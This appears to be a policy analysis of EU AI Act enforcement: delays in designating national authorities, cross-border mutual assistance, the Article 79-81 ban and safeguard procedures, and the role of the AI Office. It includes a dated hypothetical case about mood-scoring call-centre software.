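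The delay has weakened coordination between states too. If a late state's provisional member of the market surveillance sub-group comes from one body and the state later designates another, the new authority has to catch up on what the sub-group has already discussed. Until a state designates its authority, other states also lack a proper counterpart there in cross-border cases.

The delay in designating authorities had its largest effect on the law itself, because it was one of the legislators' reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The rules might have been postponed anyway for lack of standards, but this sets a bad incentive, because states that ignored a deadline helped cause a 16-month delay for the sensitive uses in Annex III and now have more time to prepare.

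From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. According to Uuk, the Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. A deployer in a state without an authority would have nowhere to send the results.

### Whether the Commission has taken states to court

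The Commission states on its website that it "may launch a formal infringement procedure" against a state that fails to designate a market surveillance authority. The procedure starts with a formal letter to the government and can end at the Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties if the state still does not comply. By early December 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, there was no public sign that the Commission had opened a procedure over missing authorities under the AI Act, although an early letter could have gone unnoticed.

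The Commission has been tougher under the Digital Services Act. In May 2025, less than fifteen months after that law's deadline, it decided to take five member states to the Court of Justice because they had failed to appoint a national coordinator or give it the necessary powers.

Civil society groups want similar pressure here. EDRi's open letter, *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation on track*, asks the Commission to use its oversight powers to make states designate their authorities and fund them properly. The Commission has not explained its restraint. It may have judged that suing a majority of the member states would achieve little while their parliaments were already working on bills, or that it would look odd to sue over one deadline while EU legislators were moving other deadlines. The first reason weakens as more states finish, and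 it was never a good reason to leave alone the six that had designated no authorities as of June.

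## How authorities handle a case that crosses borders

If one member state has no enforcement authority, that is a problem for the other 26 too, because each authority can inspect companies and give orders only on its own territory. When the documents an authority needs or the company it wants to stop are in another state, EU law lets it ask the authority there for help. It can also ban the AI system in its own state, which may oblige the other states to do the same. If the AI Office supervises the system, a national authority can only ask the AI Office to act against the provider.

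### Asking another authority for help

Chapter VI of the Market Surveillance Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024) sets out how authorities assist each other. Under Article 22, an authority can request information from its counterpart in another state if it needs the information to finish an investigation and has made all appropriate efforts to get it. The counterpart must investigate if necessary and reply without delay, within 30 days at the latest. The counterpart decides which information is relevant enough to send, even though it has not worked on the case.

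The authority that receives a request may refuse it if the request does not adequately show why the information is necessary, or if answering would substantially impair its own work. An authority with three AI specialists could honestly refuse almost any large request on the second ground. The chapter provides no appeal against a refusal. The requesting authority can raise the problem in the Union Product Compliance Network, but the Network can only make non-binding recommendations.

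Article 23 covers requests for enforcement, for example when the only way to end an infringement is to act against a company in another member state. The authority that receives the request must take the necessary measures "without delay", but there is no deadline in days. It may refuse if it has too little information, if the request would substantially impair its work, or if it considers the request contrary to EU product law. The last ground matters most for the AI Act, because an authority that interprets the Act differently can use it to refuse.

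Authorities send both kinds of request through the Information and Communication System on Market Surveillance (ICSMS), a database that the Commission runs. They fill in standard forms and write to each other directly or through their states' single liaison offices, which connect authorities across all EU product law. If they cannot agree on a language, each writes in its own and translates what it receives. The authority that opened the investigation remains responsible for it unless the other agrees to take over.

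After an in-depth check, an authority must also use ICSMS to record its test reports, any ban or withdrawal, the company's corrective action and any objections from other states. Other authorities can use these findings as evidence, so a Finnish investigator may not have to repeat a test that an Italian laboratory has already run.

### From a national ban to action in every state

Articles 79 to 81 of the AI Act determine what happens once an authority has found a problem. The AI Omnibus left them unchanged.

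The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79* starts when an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority then checks the system against all the Act's requirements. If fundamental rights are at risk, it must also inform and work with the national bodies that protect those rights.

If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct it, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if other product law sets a shorter period. Before issuing the order, it must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In urgent cases it can issue the order first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

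If the infringement extends beyond its territory, the authority tells the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered the company to do. The company must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. If the company cooperates, the case can end there, and no other authority has to act.

If the company does not take adequate action in time, the authority must ban or restrict the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It then notifies the Commission and the other states of this provisional measure. The notification describes the system, its supply chain, the risk and the company's arguments, and must indicate the type of breach. *Article 79* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists four types: a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, a shortcoming in the technical standards, and a breach of the transparency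 rules.

Once notified, the other authorities and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in all the other states must restrict the system too. Each authority takes its own national measure, so the system may disappear from some markets sooner than others.

An objection starts the Union safeguard procedure under Article 81 of the AI Act. The European Commission consults the authority and the company, then decides whether the national measure is justified. It has six months, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. These periods run from the original notification, so an objection on the last day leaves the Commission half the time. If it upholds the measure, every state must restrict the system. Otherwise, the state that acted must withdraw its measure. Article 81 does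 not suspend the measure in the meantime or specify any consequence if the Commission decides late.

The European Commission's *Article 80* sets out a variant procedure for Annex III systems that their providers classify as not high-risk. An authority that disagrees can require the provider to meet the high-risk rules, and can use the provisional measures in Article 79 if the provider refuses. This could produce many disputes once those rules apply in December 2027, because two authorities can easily disagree about whether a recruitment tool merely sorts files or influences who is hired.

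### Joint investigations

Under Article 74(11), national authorities and the Commission can propose joint activities, including joint investigations, which the AI Office helps coordinate. In the European Commission's consolidated version, the provision covers only categories of high-risk systems "found to present a serious risk across two or more Member States", so somebody must have found a serious risk before a joint investigation starts. No system legally counts as high-risk yet, so the provision is probably of no use before December 2027.

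Authorities can jointly investigate a prohibited practice under the Market Surveillance Regulation. The Board's market surveillance sub-group can set up and coordinate these investigations. The authorities can share the testing and the cost, but each must issue its own orders in its own country.

### Exchanges with the AI Office

An authority that suspects a breach involving a system under the AI Office's exclusive supervision can send the AI Office a request under Article 75(2a). The request goes through the state's single point of contact. It must name the company and the authority making the request, describe the facts, identify the rules the company allegedly broke, and give solid reasons for the suspicion.

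The European Commission's text requires the AI Office to take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months of receiving it, the AI Office must say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, explain why. If it does use them, it must keep the contact point informed of major developments and the outcome.

The Omnibus also contains a looser version of the same right. Under Article 75a, in the text on EUR-Lex, an authority with "reason to suspect" a breach may ask the AI Office to assess the matter, but the article mentions neither the contact point nor a deadline. The overlap looks like an oversight, and an authority that wants a timely answer should use the longer version.

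Authorities can also ask the AI Office for information about a general-purpose AI model. Suppose an authority is investigating high-risk CV-sorting software for discrimination, and the recruitment company cannot explain how the model it licensed was tested. If the authority has tried and failed to get this information from the model's developer, it can request it from the AI Office under Article 75(3). The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The rules on mutual assistance apply with the necessary changes, so the AI Office can presumably refuse on similar grounds. Authorities can use this right only when investigating high-risk systems, so it does not help them with the prohibitions they can enforce today.

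National authorities must also assist the AI Office with inspections on their territory. If a company obstructs an inspection, they must intervene and, where appropriate, call the police. The AI Office can ask an authority to carry out an investigation on its behalf, or borrow its experts if the authority agrees. When a case involves access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist.

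The AI Office must keep national authorities informed in return. It sends a copy of each formal request for information to the authority in the state where the company or its legal representative is based, and informs that authority before an inspection. It must also give notice before it restricts or withdraws a system on a national market, but there is no minimum notice period and that country's authority cannot veto the decision. The safeguard procedure covers measures by market surveillance authorities, so a government that objects to the AI Office's decision would probably have to challenge it in the Court of Justice.

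### An example with dates

No cross-border case or joint investigation under the AI Act has become widely known in the four months since Article 79 began to apply, though one could be under way with little publicity. This section therefore uses a hypothetical case.

A company in Turin sells software that scores the mood of call-centre workers from their voices. The software runs on the company's own small model, so national authorities supervise it. The Act bans the sale and use of systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre in Tampere, Finland, uses the software, and one of its workers complains.

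| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | The worker complains to the Finnish authority, which asks the company for its technical documents | Set by the authority |
| 4 January 2027 | The documents have not arrived, so the Finnish authority requests them from Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency through ICSMS | Reply by 3 February (30 days) |
| 11 February | The Finnish authority concludes that the tool is illegal and invites the company to respond | At least 10 working days, to 25 February |
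| 26 February | It orders the company to withdraw the tool, and informs the Commission and the other states | At most 15 working days, to 19 March |
| 22 March | The company has done nothing, so the Finnish authority bans the tool in Finland and notifies the Commission and the other states | Both periods below start |
| 21 April | Last day for objections | 30 days |
| 21 May | Last day for the Commission's decision, if there is an objection | 60 days |

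The company must also have a chance to respond to the ban itself, and the Finnish authority can arrange this during the 15 working days. The authority can deal with the call centre separately, since using the tool at work is also banned. It does not need Italian documents to see that the software scores moods.

If nobody objects by 21 April, the Italian agency and the authorities in the other 25 states have to act against the tool in their own countries. That is four and a half months after the complaint, which is quick for a procedure involving 27 countries. This timeline depends on the Italian agency answering the request and the Finnish authority needing only a week to assess the documents.

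The Italian agency might instead object on 19 April, arguing that the software detects dangerous levels of stress and so falls under the safety exception. The Commission would then have 32 days to consult the Finnish authority and the company and reach a decision. That is very little time to decide how far a prohibition extends, and the decision would affect every similar product in the EU.

The deadlines are longer for a breach of the transparency rules. If the company's product were a chatbot that failed to identify itself as AI, and the Finnish authority notified its ban on the same day, other states could object until 22 June and the Commission could take until 22 September.

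### The same case without an authority

Suppose the call centre is in Vienna, and Austria still has no market surveillance authority. The case fails at the first step, because nobody in Austria can take the complaint or evaluate the tool. The worker could write to the Italian agency, which can investigate the company in Turin and order it to withdraw the software throughout the EU. But the Italian agency has no power over the Austrian employer, which can keep using any copy it already has that works without the company's help.

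If the call centre is back in Tampere but the company is in Vienna, the request for information on 4 January fails, because there is no Austrian authority to compel the company to hand over its documents. The Finnish authority can try to manage without them by examining the call centre's copy, buying another under a cover identity, and reverse-engineering it. This takes longer and requires more skill, but it may be enough to justify a ban in Finland.

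The last step also fails, because Austria must restrict the software once the Finnish measure counts as justified but has no market surveillance authority to do it. The company can then keep selling the software at home. Austria could not have objected to the Finnish ban either, because only a market surveillance authority or the Commission can object. A government that thinks one of its companies has been treated unfairly therefore has its own reason to designate an authority.

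An authority can be hard to find if it is missing from the European Commission's public list of contact points, though authorities can also look each other up in ICSMS.

### The lack of a lead authority

For cases that remain with national authorities, the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's lead authority. Any authority can act against a system on its own market, wherever the provider is based.

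This prevents a slow or lenient home authority from delaying enforcement in other countries. In the example, the Finnish authority could ban the tool even if the Italian agency refused to send the documents. A provider also gains little from putting its headquarters in a country with a lenient authority. This is a considerable advantage because countries differ so much in their capacity to enforce the Act.

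Authorities can duplicate each other's work because Articles 79 and 34 do not require them to announce that they are opening an investigation. An authority has to inform other states after it has evaluated a system and found an infringement that crosses borders, and it must enter its results in ICSMS after an in-depth check. Five authorities could therefore spend months testing the same mood-scoring software while the company answers five sets of questions. The existing rules offer a partial remedy because they let authorities add other useful information to the database. The market surveillance sub-group could recommend that authorities register each case when they open it and agree early on who does the testing.

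Disagreement between authorities is harder to resolve, because one authority can ban the tool even if another has examined it and found it legal. The Commission can settle the dispute once an authority has banned the tool and an objection has been raised, but the safeguard procedure does not cover fines, so two authorities could each fine the provider over the same software. Article 99 requires them to take account of fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same infringement, which should limit the total but does not determine which authority fines first.

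Supporters of centralisation can argue that moving cases to the AI Office solves both problems. One body investigates the provider, so there is one file and one reading of the law, and no authority has to wait for 26 others to object. The argument is strong for a chatbot with users in every member state, where 27 separate investigations would be wasteful. Centralisation helps less with the small providers that stay under national supervision, and national authorities still supervise most employers and other deployers even when the AI Office handles the provider.

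The solution also depends on the AI Office having enough staff. The Omnibus requires the office to have "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. A recital mentions a "sufficient number" of permanent staff but gives no figure.

If the company in Turin had built its tool on its own general-purpose model, the Finnish authority would have had to refer the case to the AI Office. The AI Office would have had to answer a request received on 4 January by 4 May, two weeks after an unopposed Finnish ban would have taken effect across the EU under the national procedure. In its answer, it would only have had to say whether it intended to act. The AI Office has no deadline for finishing an investigation, but it generally loses its power to penalise an infringement five years after the infringement ends.

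An understaffed AI Office could thus become a bottleneck, as a lead authority can under the GDPR. If it declines a case because it has more urgent ones, the national authority receives an explanation but still cannot act against the provider. The legislators could have let the national authority take the case back after a refusal, which would have kept the benefits of central enforcement without making every case depend on the AI Office's workload.
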